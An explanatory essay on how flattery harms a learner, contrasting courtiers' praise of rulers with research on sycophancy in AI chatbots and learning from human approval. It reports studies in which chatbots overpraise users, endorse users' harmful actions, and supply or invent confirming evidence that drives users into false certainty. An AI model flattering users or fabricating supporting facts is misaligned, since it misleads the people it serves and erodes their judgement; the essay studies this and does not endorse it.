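# Whether flattery corrupts a learner through false information, reinforcement or self-image

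## Flattery of the powerful and learning from approval

The belief that flattery ruins powerful people is very old, and business writers still repeat it almost unchanged. Montaigne held that nothing poisons monarchs more than flattery. *Flattery* (Eylon and Heyd, 2008), a philosophical study, quotes his remark and also draws on warnings from Plato and the Book of Proverbs. Modern warnings usually concern chief executives. *Mirror, mirror* (Henretty, 2012), an interview with the management scholar Ithai Stern, warns executives who never hear dissent that they could be ruining their organisations. *The evils of yes-men and groupthink* (CBS News) similarly argues that chief executives surrounded by yes-men grow overconfident and stick to bad strategies.

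People who claim that courtiers' praise leads rulers astray usually don't explain how. A king might lose a war after years of hearing that his army is the best in Europe. The praise may have given him false beliefs about his army, rewarded him for attacking, or inflated his opinion of his own generalship, and the remedy depends on which. An honest intelligence report would help if he had overestimated his army, but it might do nothing if he attacked because he wanted praise.

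"Ruin" is also vague. Eylon and Heyd mean that flattery corrupts the character of the person who receives it. In the business version, flattery harms the executive's judgement, making him too sure of himself to change course. A ruler can lose a war through overconfidence and remain a decent man, so evidence that praise spoils judgement is not evidence that it spoils goals or morals. Vanity may also be a cause of flattery rather than a result. Eylon and Heyd allow that a powerful superior may lure an otherwise respectful subordinate into flattery, in which case the superior was vain before he was praised.

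Researchers were slow to study how flattery affects its target. Park, Westphal and Stern (2011), who surveyed American chief executives about it in *Set up for a Fall*, remarked that earlier work had mostly asked what flatterers gain and had said little about their targets. Twelve years later, in *Too Naïve to Lead*, Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023) still judged the effect on the target to be less familiar than the effect on the flatterer. Their experiments, with 4,612 participants, concern harm to the leader's reputation. Onlookers who see a leader reward a flatterer may think the leader naive, and this could happen even if the praise left the leader's beliefs and habits unchanged.

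### Flattery and opinion conformity

Flattery is praise that exceeds what the speaker believes or what the facts warrant, given to please. Eylon and Heyd compare it to counterfeit money. Unlike a bribe of gold coins, which keeps its value after the deal, a compliment loses its value as a compliment once the speaker's aim is to win favour. They extend the point to accurate praise, since the listener learns nothing from a compliment that the flatterer would have given whether or not it was true.

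Flattery need not contain anything false. Before their survey, Park and colleagues interviewed 23 senior managers and directors. One manager recalled telling a chief executive that he had done a nice job of leading his company through a rough patch, without mentioning that conditions across the industry had improved at the same time and could have been the main reason for the recovery.

Opinion conformity is expressing more agreement than one feels. Park and colleagues asked managers in a survey how often they had pointed out opinions they shared with the chief executive, even when they did not completely share his or her view. They treat this as an indirect form of flattery, since agreeing with someone's opinion also endorses that person's judgement. But praise and agreement do not always occur together. A courtier may call the king a genius while advising against the war, or support the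 war without mentioning the king.

### Why power attracts flattery

People mostly flatter those with more power than they have. Eylon and Heyd observe that bosses and teachers can compliment their subordinates and students, but that nobody would normally call this flattery. They describe people of status and power as the "natural objects" of flattery.

Park and colleagues explain the pattern by what the flatterer stands to gain. Flattery works because people tend to like those who seem to think highly of them, and because someone who has received a compliment feels some pressure to return the favour. A high-status chief executive can recommend the flatterer for board seats and senior posts, influence their pay and support their proposals. A junior colleague can do very little for them, although complimenting either one takes about the same effort. People far below the target in rank also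 have more to gain from favour, and they tend to overestimate how much influence the powerful have.

Competition then inflates the praise. If ten managers want one executive's attention, an ordinary compliment does not stand out, so each manager has a reason to exaggerate a little more. As leaders gain power, they should therefore receive more praise, but less accurate praise.

Fear can produce the same result without any hope of gain. INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, describes how managers under the American executive Al Dunlap may have thought flattery the safest way to deal with an intimidating boss. Rubick (2021), in *Everyone lies to leaders*, describes a milder case from his own career as a software manager. On the day his company announced his promotion, colleagues in meeting after meeting began telling him that his suggestions were the right approach. This is only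 an anecdote, but it suggests that they were responding to his new rank, since his ability presumably hadn't changed that day.

People who are flattered more do not necessarily believe it more. Eylon and Heyd point out that powerful people often know they are targets and grow suspicious, and that some come to dismiss all praise, even when it is sincere. These leaders have a different problem, because they can no longer learn anything from praise.

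### How a language model learns from approval

A learner is any person or system whose beliefs or behaviour change in response to feedback. By this definition, a king and a language model are both learners. A language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time, and its weights, a very large set of stored numbers, determine how it responds to any text it is given.

Developers first set a model's weights by training it to predict the next fragment in an enormous body of text. The resulting model can reproduce a great deal of information but is awkward to talk to. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the next stage of training, describes a model at this point that was given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with Jeb Bush, John McCain and facts about the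 calendar. A model with further training named the president, gave his dates in office and stopped.

Part of that further training uses human approval and starts with people judging outputs. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a person picks the better of two answers to the same request, because direct numerical scores tend to be inconsistent. In other set-ups, people say how strongly they prefer one answer, or give a thumbs up or thumbs down. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong.

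People cannot judge every answer a model will ever write, so developers train a reward model, a model that learns from human judgements to predict which outputs people will approve of. It gives each answer a score. A common formula, the Bradley-Terry model, links scores to choices. If answers A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), then

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

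With equal scores, the prediction is 50 per cent. A lead of one point makes it about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points about 88. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made. The formula has no term for truth, so accuracy raises a score only to the extent that the judges noticed and preferred it.

The scores then serve as the reward in training. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes this penalty among the basic parts of the method. If people who compare replies to amateur poems usually pick the warmer one, the reward model will learn that pattern, and the language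 model will become warmer about poems that no judge has read.

The reward in training is a number that changes the model's weights, whether or not the model enjoys anything, wants the number or has any representation of it. The everyday meaning of "reward" can mislead here because it suggests something enjoyed, as a dog enjoys a biscuit.

Modern training also uses more than approval. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, explains that some methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on people's choices. Developers also use other AI models as judges and rewards that a computer can check, such as whether the answer to a mathematical problem is correct. Lambert describes human feedback as now just one piece of the process. A current model therefore depends less on approval than a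 simple account of the method suggests.

### Weights and context

After training, ordinary use does not change a model's weights, also called parameters, but the context differs from one conversation to the next. The context is the text given to the model, including the user's messages and any documents or notes that the software adds. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) state that an answer depends on both the knowledge in the model's parameters and the information in its context.

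Context alone can measurably change how readily a model agrees with a user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the same questions with and without a profile of the user placed just before them, with no retraining in between. The profile made the models about seven percentage points more likely to agree when they should have objected.

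A user who tells a model that it is the finest mathematician alive may affect its next answer, but the praise does not change the model's weights, and a stranger who opens a new conversation gets the same model as before. The praise could still have an effect beyond the conversation in two ways. Some products save notes from one conversation and insert them into the next. Companies also collect ratings during everyday use, and Lambert notes that some of these may feed into the training of later models. A king, by contrast, cannot be reset after a conversation, so what a courtier tells him at breakfast can shape his decision at noon and his habits ten years later.

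### Who flatters whom

Research on AI and flattery mostly concerns sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or praise its user at the expense of accuracy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that the word has drifted from its dictionary sense of insincere, self-interested praise of the powerful. AI researchers generally assume nothing about motive and look only at the pattern in the outputs. Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, 94 per cent of whom considered sycophancy a significant problem. Most of the experts recognised open flattery as sycophantic, but they were divided over softened criticism.

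Leaving out the motive seems wise. Shapira and colleagues told four models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim skewed the answers by a similar amount in both conditions, although a model trying to please the user would be expected to defer more when the user would see the answer. The models did follow an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. But at least part of what looks like a wish to please may be a general tendency to give too much weight to whatever is in the context.

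Agreement and praise need to be measured separately, in models as in courtiers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count agreement as sycophantic only when the situation calls for correction or doubt, since confirming a correct answer is not servile. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) identified excessive praise by comparing how much a model gave with how much the user's contribution and expected ability warranted. Among models from the first half of 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 12 per cent of responses, GPT-5.4 in 15 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 32 per cent. The rate varied widely by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised users in 42 per cent of responses about moral reasoning but in only 0.3 per cent of those about chemistry, where an answer is plainly right or wrong.

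Today the flattery runs mainly from machines to people, and several experiments have examined its effects. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than other people did. In their experiments, with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic system made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* describes work by Rathje and colleagues in which such systems made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence. These experiments are useful evidence about human learners because the experimenter controls the flattery, which no one can do at a real court, but they do not show what praise does to an AI system.

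When a model learns from users' approval, the usual roles are reversed and the model is the one being praised. The comparison with flattery is imperfect because someone who clicks a thumbs up is rarely trying to please the model. The approval may be undeserved because the person was in a hurry, didn't know enough to spot a mistake or enjoyed being agreed with. This is mistaken approval rather than flattery, though its effect on the learner could be the same. Undeserved praise can also go both ways in one exchange. A model overpraises a poem, the delighted poet gives the response a thumbs up, and the rating goes into the data for the next round of training.

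Power-induced drift is a change in a person's or system's dispositions caused by gaining power. An AI system that behaves well while it has little power might change in this way as its power grows, and flattery or approval might be part of the cause.

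## Three ways praise can harm a learner, and how to tell them apart

A single compliment can mislead a learner, reinforce a bad habit and inflate the learner's self-image at once, so telling these harms apart requires an exact definition and a test for each.

Existing classifications mostly sort flattery by its content. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), for example, distinguishes AI systems that go along with a user's false factual claim from those that go along with the user's judgement or feelings. Such classifications describe what the flatterer does, but not how it affects the user. A chatbot that confirms a false claim may mislead the user. It may also make him more likely to repeat the claim because he enjoys the approval, even after he learns it is false.

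### Definitions and tests

In the false-information channel, flattery harms the learner because the learner takes it as evidence about the world or about its own work. For example, a general hears that his last siege was brilliant and concludes that sieges work. One can test for this channel by telling him that the praise is worthless, perhaps because the court would have praised any siege. If the harm then stops, false information was the cause.

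In the reinforcement channel, praise does harm by making the praised behaviour more frequent, whatever the learner believes. The test is whether the harm continues when the learner's beliefs are accurate. A general may know that his sieges usually fail and still besiege cities because the court cheers when he does. A language model needs no belief about the praise, because training shifts its weights towards high-scoring answers whatever the reason for the score.

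Praise can harm a learner through self-image when it raises the learner's estimate of itself, which then changes how it treats later evidence and other people. The usual sign is that the learner's behavior also changes in matters nobody praised. For example, if a court has praised a general only for his sieges and he starts overruling the treasurer about taxes, that suggests the harm came through self-image.

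These tests can mislead. Eylon and Heyd argue that flattery normally succeeds only when its target believes the compliment is honest, so telling someone that praise is worthless may also spoil the pleasure of it. The harm would then stop even if reinforcement, rather than false information, had caused it. It is safer to correct the learner's beliefs about the siege and leave the cheering in place.

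Spread from one task to another is even weaker evidence that self-image is the cause. A general who believes he is good at sieges might reasonably infer that he is good at logistics, and a model that has learned to respond warmly to poems may start responding warmly to essays without representing anything about itself. To attribute the harm to self-image, one would also have to show that the learner's estimate of itself had risen and that lowering it reduced the harm.

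### A worked example

Suppose a ruler favours a campaign plan that succeeds 40 per cent of the time, and his advisers know of an alternative that succeeds 60 per cent of the time. He should choose the alternative, but any one of the three channels alone can stop him from doing so.

Praise can harm a learner by giving him false information. The ruler has tried his plan ten times and won four times. His courtiers congratulate him on the four victories and on three of the defeats, which they describe as victories. He therefore estimates the plan's success rate at 70 per cent and prefers it to the alternative. If he had an accurate list of results, he would estimate 40 per cent and switch.

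For reinforcement, suppose instead that he knows both success rates. Count a victory as worth 1 to him and a defeat as worth 0. The courtiers applaud whenever he follows his own plan, win or lose, and the applause is worth 0.3 to him. Then

value of his own plan = 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7

value of the alternative = 0.6

He picks the worse plan without making any factual mistake, so a better intelligence report would not change his mind. Any applause worth more than 0.2 would lead him to the same choice, as long as the courtiers applaud only the worse plan. If they applauded both, the better plan would be worth 0.9 and he would choose it.

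This arithmetic describes a ruler who weighs the applause he expects. Another ruler might choose the same plan without weighing anything, out of a habit formed by past applause. Accurate beliefs would not cure either ruler, so both fit the definition. If the court stopped applauding, the first ruler would switch plans at once, since his plan would be worth only 0.4 to him, while the second ruler's habit might take years to fade.

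The self-image case turns on how he treats bad news. Suppose that he starts out 60 per cent confident that he was right to prefer his plan. Years of hearing that he is a genius then raise his trust in his own judgement to 95 per cent. A report of failure arrives, of a kind that is three times as likely if he is wrong as if he is right. The report should divide the odds that he is right by three:

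at 60 per cent, odds of 3 to 2 become 1 to 2, or 33 per cent

at 95 per cent, odds of 19 to 1 become 19 to 3, or 86 per cent

After the same report, the modest ruler thinks he is probably wrong, while the flattered one is still nearly sure he is right. It would take three independent reports of this kind to bring the flattered ruler's confidence below 50 per cent. He gives each report the weight it deserves, and his only error is starting out too confident. If praise had also taught him to think his critics are fools, he would give the reports less weight as well, and even three might not be enough.

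### An inflated self-image is also a false belief

One objection is that the self-image channel is only a special case of the false-information channel, because the ruler's 95 per cent is another false belief. The objection holds if he reached that figure by taking the courtiers' word for it, since he was then misinformed about himself just as he might be about his army.

Distinguishing the two is still useful in practice. Reports of failure tend to correct a false belief about one plan, which affects decisions about that plan, but the ruler's false belief about his own judgement affects every dispute and weakens the effect of the reports that might have corrected it. A high opinion of oneself is also harmless when it is accurate. If the ruler really were right 95 per cent of the time in such cases, 86 per cent would be the correct answer after one bad report.

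Beliefs about oneself may also be harder to correct. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments, with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. The researchers gave the students false feedback on an unfamiliar task, so that some thought they had done well and others badly. They then explained that they had chosen the feedback at random beforehand. The feedback's effect on the students' opinions of their own ability partly survived this explanation. A fuller debriefing, which also described how such impressions persist, generally removed this effect.

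This complicates the test for false information. A ruler who clings to his plan after learning that the praise was worthless might be responding to the applause, or he might still half-believe what the courtiers told him. Telling people they were deceived can work, though. In *Unringing the bell*, researchers tried to plant a false memory, and 52 per cent of participants believed before the debriefing that the invented event had happened, compared with 6.8 per cent immediately afterwards and 8 per cent three days later. That experiment concerned events, not ability, and Greenspan and Loftus (2022) note that researchers have done little work on whether debriefing fully undoes a deception. A fair version of the test would therefore involve explaining to the learner how the praise misled them, then checking what they still believe.

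### Separating the channels in experiments

Experiments with chatbots can vary the facts and the flattery independently. Rathje, Ye, Globig and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, had 3,285 people talk to chatbots about political topics such as gun control. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, reports that the last of the three experiments had 1,183 participants and used two kinds of agreeable chatbot. One kind supplied one-sided facts, and the other only validated the person's view. It was the facts that made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the validation made the conversation enjoyable.

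*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) describes an experiment with a similar design on ranked-choice voting, a policy that many participants knew little about. The experiment varied whether the search results favoured the policy and whether the AI system's tone was neutral or highly sycophantic. The slant of the information strongly affected attitudes, and the flattering tone had a smaller, separate effect.

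Both results suggest that, at least for political opinions, much of the influence people attribute to flattery comes from the information that accompanies it. They provide much less evidence about reinforcement, because building a habit takes repeated approval, and these were brief encounters in which nobody had to choose the same action repeatedly.

Rathje and colleagues also found something closer to spread. After talking about politics with an agreeable chatbot, people were more inclined to rate themselves better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. The chatbot may have praised some of these traits directly, for instance by calling people thoughtful while affirming their views. The higher ratings for empathy are a stronger sign of spread than those for intelligence, because an argument about gun control gives a person little evidence of their own empathy. But a higher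 self-rating is not in itself a harm, so the case for the self-image channel also requires showing that the same people went on to treat evidence or other people worse because of it.

### Hard cases

**True but selective praise.** Suppose the courtiers congratulate the ruler on his four victories and never mention his six defeats. Every statement is true, but he hears only about the good results. This still belongs to the false-information channel, which depends on what the learner concludes. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyse the general problem, in which evidence chosen to confirm a belief makes a person more certain without bringing him closer to the truth. Someone has to tell the ruler how the courtiers chose their statements, since correcting them one by one would not help.

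**Praise that the learner knows to be insincere.** *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) suggests that flattery can affect people even when they know it is insincere, so it may not work only by misinforming them. In the study, 41 people worked on a task with a computer, and some received praise that they knew had nothing to do with how well they had done. They still reported better moods and rated their own performance higher than people who got neutral feedback. The sample was small, and a good mood might be enough to explain the higher ratings. Even so, the result casts doubt on the idea that telling people that flattery is insincere would make it harmless.

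A ruler who sees through a compliment may also learn something true from it. Eylon and Heyd accept that people can enjoy flattery they know is insincere, partly because it is gratifying to be worth flattering. A king who notices that everyone is lying to please him has good evidence that he is powerful, but he goes wrong if he treats it as evidence that he is wise. Eylon and Heyd also discuss the scene in Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar* in which Decius boasts that he flatters Caesar by telling him that he hates flatterers, which appeals to Caesar's confidence that he can spot flattery.

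**Silence where criticism was due.** A listener may draw a conclusion from an adviser's silence just as he would from praise, although an adviser who says nothing has not flattered anyone. Eylon and Heyd would call some silences tact, which they describe as leaving things unsaid to spare another person embarrassment. Suppose the ruler thinks a new plan is as likely to be bad as good, and believes that his advisers object to 80 per cent of bad plans and never to good ones. When nobody objects, he can reasonably put the chance that the plan is bad at 17 per cent. But if fear has cut their objections to 10 per cent of bad plans, the right figure is 47 per cent. His false belief about his advisers has misled him, though none of them has said anything untrue.

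Silence can also work through reinforcement. If objections used to deter him from making rash plans, he may start making them again once the objections stop, even if he knows exactly why everyone has gone quiet.

**Praise of a person and praise of a result.** Whether praise is directed at a result ("that was a fine siege") or a person ("you are a great general") is not a reliable guide to whether it works through false information or self-image. Psychologists distinguish praise of a person, of a process such as effort, and of an outcome. In *Person versus process praise and criticism* (Kamins and Dweck, 1999), 64 young children acted out tasks in which they succeeded and received one of these three kinds of praise, then acted out a setback. Those who had received person praise showed more helplessness and self-blame than those who had received process praise.

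So person praise does affect how learners see themselves, but it made these children easier to discourage, while the story of the ruined ruler requires the opposite effect. Corpus and Lepper (2007) explain that person praise may teach children to infer their overall worth from how they perform, which does no damage until they fail. In *Effects of person versus process praise on student motivation*, Haimovitz and Corpus (2011) found a related pattern in adults. They gave 111 college students puzzles, praise and then a failure, and process praise left the students more motivated and feeling more competent than person praise did. The experiments found the harm after people knew they had failed, and a ruler whose courtiers hide every defeat never learns that he has, so the experiments are poor evidence that person praise makes people arrogant.

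Chatbots mostly praise outcomes. Vennemeyer and colleagues used an AI model to classify each sentence of praise from four chatbots as praise of the person, the process or the outcome, and checked a sample against human labels. Outcome praise was the most common kind in all four, both overall and among the praise they judged excessive. They then sorted the praise again by the quality it attributed to the user or the work. Depending on the chatbot, 20 to 44 per cent of responses praised the user's insight, and this kind of praise was most often excessive. Praise for getting something done appeared in 13 to 23 per cent of responses but was excessive in only about 5 per cent.

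Praise for an outcome can also be praise for the person. One chatbot called an unimpressive piece of moral reasoning a strong answer that most people would not reach naturally. This counts as outcome praise, but a user who accepted it would almost have to conclude that he reasons better than most people. The wording of a compliment therefore does not establish whether it works through false information, reinforcement or self-image.

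Vennemeyer and colleagues also found that the amount of praise barely depended on what users deserved. They estimated how much praise each exchange warranted. For GPT-5.4, warranted praise rose nearly 200-fold from the least deserving tenth of exchanges to the most deserving tenth, while the praise that the chatbot gave varied only about fourfold. Its compliments therefore carry little information, and users who trusted them as they would a careful teacher's praise would often be misled. The study did not measure how the praise affected users, so it cannot show how many make that mistake.

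### Worse beliefs, worse habits and worse goals

Saying that praise "corrupts" someone can mean that it gives him worse beliefs, worse habits or worse goals. The ruler who counts seven victories instead of four has a worse belief, but his aims may be as decent as ever. The corruption of character that Eylon and Heyd describe is likewise self-delusion. They treat susceptibility to flattery as a vice of weakness rather than wickedness, and add that trusting people are among the most vulnerable.

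Habits of thought lie somewhere between beliefs and goals. In *Epistemic Corruption and Social Oppression*, Kidd uses "epistemic corruption" for damage to the character traits a person relies on in forming beliefs, such as open-mindedness, and distinguishes it from moral corruption. An influence may give someone a new vice or activate a dormant one. It may also strengthen an existing vice, make it harder to dislodge, or extend it to new subjects, as when someone dogmatic only about music becomes dogmatic about politics too. This spread to new subjects is the reason to suspect that flattery corrupts through self-image. Kidd thinks such damage usually builds up over a long time, which is a reason not to expect much of it from a single laboratory conversation.

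Changed goals are the most serious possibility and the hardest to establish. The ruler who values applause at 0.3 has a goal that competes with winning, but the courtiers may not have given it to him. If he always valued applause that much, they exploited an existing weakness. If he valued it at only 0.05 when he was crowned, the years of applause changed what he wants. At his coronation he would have chosen the better plan, because 0.45 is less than 0.6.

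*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how such a change can happen without a flatterer. Value capture occurs when a simplified measure of something a person values, often a score, comes to dominate his decisions. For example, someone joins Twitter to connect with people and ends up caring more about likes. Nguyen distinguishes this from merely responding to incentives. When a magazine began ranking American law schools, administrators had to chase the rankings even if their own values stayed the same, whereas many applicants came to care about the rankings themselves. He also describes an intermediate case, in which an academic still says that he values truth but judges his work by citation counts. Similarly, a ruler could sincerely say that he wants victory while using applause to judge whether he has won, so asking him about his goals would not reveal the problem.

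Praise may also change a learner's goals by changing their self-image. Blank (2015), in *Mary Astell on Flattery and Self-Esteem*, finds this argument in the work of Astell, an English philosopher who wrote about flattery in the 1690s. Astell thought that men's flattery taught women to prize themselves for attracting male attention and to undervalue their own virtue. On this view, flatterers exaggerate how well someone meets her own standards and also help to set those standards. The worked example leaves out this route from praise to worse goals, though Astell's argument is philosophical rather than empirical and concerns a particular society.

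People can behave worse without their goals having changed. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants became less willing to repair a conflict and more convinced that they were in the right. The Decoder adds that the models tested endorsed users' actions even when those involved deception or harm to others. The participants' reluctance can look like moral corruption, but a person who thinks he did nothing wrong has little reason to apologise, however much he cares about treating others fairly. To find out whether their goals had changed, an experimenter would have to persuade them that they had been at fault and then see whether they still refused to repair the conflict.

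## How false information from flatterers misleads a careful reasoner

Subordinates can have good reason to tell a boss what the boss already believes, even when the boss is not vain and wants the truth. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, traces this to subjective evaluation of work. A worker whose pay depends on a supervisor's judgement gains by conforming to the supervisor's opinion.

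Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* restates the logic in simple terms. A boss has only a rough idea of a number she needs, such as the best setting for a machine. She pays an employee to investigate and wants to reward careful work. If nobody will ever learn the right number, she can only compare his answer with her own estimate. This policy makes some sense, because careful work usually brings his answer closer to hers when both are estimating the same number, but it also rewards him for finding out what she thinks.

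Suppose a careful reasoner guesses 60 and a flatterer's investigation points to 100. If he knows her guess, he earns more by reporting something close to 60. She may then treat his report as independent support, though it is partly based on her own guess. If she understands his incentives, she can discount the agreement, but she still won't learn that his investigation pointed to 100.

Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty, so yes-men are not inevitable even in theory. The blog Overcoming Bias objects that Prendergast's model does not fit real bosses very well. A boss in the model should hide her opinion until the worker has reported, yet bosses surrounded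 by yes-men usually make their opinions clear. They may want to show dominance, or their own superiors may see disagreement from subordinates as a sign of a bad manager.

A laboratory experiment supports the idea that people have an incentive to flatter those who can reward them. In *Ingratiation and Favoritism* (Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval, 2012), groups of three workers answered quiz questions while a manager decided which of them would get a larger payment. Everyone had already given opinions on art, music, immigration and a carbon tax, and the workers could revise theirs after seeing the manager's. Where the two had disagreed, workers moved towards the manager's opinion 57 per cent of the time if the manager set their pay, and 32 per cent of the time if pay was random. So much of the conformity was strategic, though some workers conformed even when they had nothing to gain.

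Most managers in the experiment rewarded good scores, but many also favoured workers who seemed to agree with them. When the researchers tied the managers' pay to the workers' scores, the managers focused more on scores, but the workers kept conforming as before. The opinions were unrelated to the quiz, so this is evidence of why people conform, not of how conformity affects a manager's judgement.

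In *The Prince*, written in the sixteenth century, Machiavelli proposes a remedy. A prince can discourage flattery by showing that the truth does not offend him, but if everyone may speak frankly to him, he loses respect. Machiavelli therefore advises him to pick a few wise counsellors and let only them speak freely, and only about what he asks. He should question them about everything, favour them more the more frankly they speak, and show his anger when he learns that someone has kept the truth from him.

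A prince can reward frankness only if he recognises it. Prendergast's boss faces the same limit, because she can check a report only against her own opinion. Machiavelli partly concedes this when he says that a prince who is not wise himself will never take good advice. Counsellors who speak only when asked may also say nothing about a mistake that the prince has never thought to question.

### Examples chosen to fit a belief

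Flattery can mislead even someone who weighs every piece of evidence correctly and lacks the vanity that Machiavelli thought made flatterers successful. Batista and Griffiths, in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove this for a Bayesian reasoner, who changes her beliefs by exactly as much as the evidence warrants. She tells a chatbot her current theory, and it replies with examples of the kind her theory predicts. Her only mistake is to take these examples for a fair sample of the world.

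In one example, a large group of people are trying to work out what is in an urn. Each is 60 per cent sure of theory A, that 80 per cent of the balls are red, and 40 per cent sure of theory B, that only 20 per cent are. Each person names a theory to the chatbot, and 60 in every 100 name A. The chatbot then shows each person a ball drawn as if the theory they named were true.

Of every 100 people, 56 see a red ball, and their confidence in A rises to 86 per cent. The other 44 see a ball of another colour, and their confidence in A falls to 27 per cent. The group's average confidence in A is still exactly 60 per cent, whichever theory is true. If the balls had come from the real urn, the average would have risen to 74 per cent if A was true and fallen to 39 per cent if B was true.

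So the chatbot has made most people more confident without bringing the group closer to the truth. Someone who keeps naming the same theory will get more examples that fit it and become even more confident. Batista and Griffiths point out that this can happen without wishful thinking or a preference for agreeable evidence.

In a test of this idea, 557 people tried a version of a well-known puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. They saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to discover the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds they guessed the rule and said how confident they were, and between rounds a chatbot gave them another sequence that was supposed to help. Most people who see 2-4-6 think of a narrower rule, such as "even numbers that go up by two".

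The experiment had five conditions. The first chatbot had instructions to give sequences that fitted the person's guess, such as 8-10-12. The second had instructions to give sequences that obeyed the true rule but broke the guess, such as 2-8-14. The third took random even numbers from a prepared list, regardless of the guess. The fourth, the default chatbot, was GPT-5.1 with no instructions about choosing sequences. The fifth, the "agreeable" chatbot, also had no instructions about sequences, but it had instructions to validate people enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent.

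With random sequences, 29.5 per cent of people found the rule, compared with 14.1 per cent with sequences chosen to break their guess, 11.8 per cent with the agreeable chatbot, 8.4 per cent with sequences chosen to fit their guess, and 5.9 per cent with the default chatbot.

Not all of these differences are reliable. The gap between random sequences and the default chatbot is large and clearly significant, although that comparison was not among the study's main predictions. The default chatbot also did worse than the one whose sequences contradicted people's guesses, but the difference was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043). The comparison closest to the theory, between sequences that fitted the guess and sequences that contradicted it, showed no significant difference in discovery.

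The results for confidence are much stronger. On a scale from 0 to 100, confidence rose by 9.5 points among people who saw sequences that fit their guess and by 5.4 among those who used the default chatbot. It fell by 20.6 points when the sequences contradicted their guess and by 56.8 when the sequences were random. About 70 per cent of people who saw random sequences still failed to find the rule, but they mostly stopped being sure of a wrong one. These results should also be read with some caution, because 16 per cent of the random group never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2 per cent of the group whose sequences fit their guess.

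People with the agreeable chatbot found the rule about twice as often as people with the default one. If a flattering tone caused the harm, they should have done worst, so the discovery rates don't suggest that enthusiasm did extra harm. The comparison only partly separates flattering tone from flattering evidence, because the agreeable chatbot also chose its own sequences. The paper also does not report a direct test between the two conditions.

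The puzzle was short and nobody had strong feelings about it, but *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found a weaker version of the same pattern on questions that people disagree about. Its 200 participants talked with chatbots about questions such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. There was no detectable difference between the flattering and objective chatbots in how often people changed their opinions, but the objective one was more likely than an ordinary chatbot to leave them less confident. With only about 50 people per chatbot, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on opinions. People also rated the objective chatbot as less respectful and less satisfying, which suggests why they might choose flatterers over honest advisers.

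### How a small doubt becomes a certainty

The puzzle lasted three rounds. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a computer model to study what happens across a hundred rounds. They wanted to explain cases like that of Eugene Torres, an accountant who began by using a chatbot for office work and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe.

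In one example, a user is trying to decide whether vaccines are safe, which they are. She starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that they are safe. Each round has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70 per cent chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two facts, such as two news stories. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the falsehood.
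3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial reply picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. A flattering reply gives whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if the chatbot has to invent it.
4. The user updates her belief correctly, except that she assumes every reply is impartial.

A fact that suggests vaccines are dangerous has a 3/5 chance of turning up if they are dangerous and a 2/5 chance if they are safe. Hearing one should therefore multiply her odds that they are dangerous by

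(3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5

A fact on the other side divides the odds by 1.5. One such fact moves an undecided user only from 50 to 60 per cent. But if she hears 12 more facts on the false side than on the true side, her odds become

1.5¹² ≈ 130 to 1

which is just over 99 per cent. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral, on the grounds that someone so sure might act on the belief, for instance by cancelling a vaccination. With an impartial chatbot it takes a freakish run of news, and the chance of its ever happening is below 1 per cent.

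A chatbot that flatters in every reply confirms whatever the user says. If she first voices a doubt about vaccines, the chatbot supports it, which makes her more likely to voice it again and receive more support. In the simulations, half of these users became convinced of the falsehood and half of the truth, depending on what they had said first, although the chatbot was not designed to promote either. Even when it flattered in only a tenth of its replies, catastrophic spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

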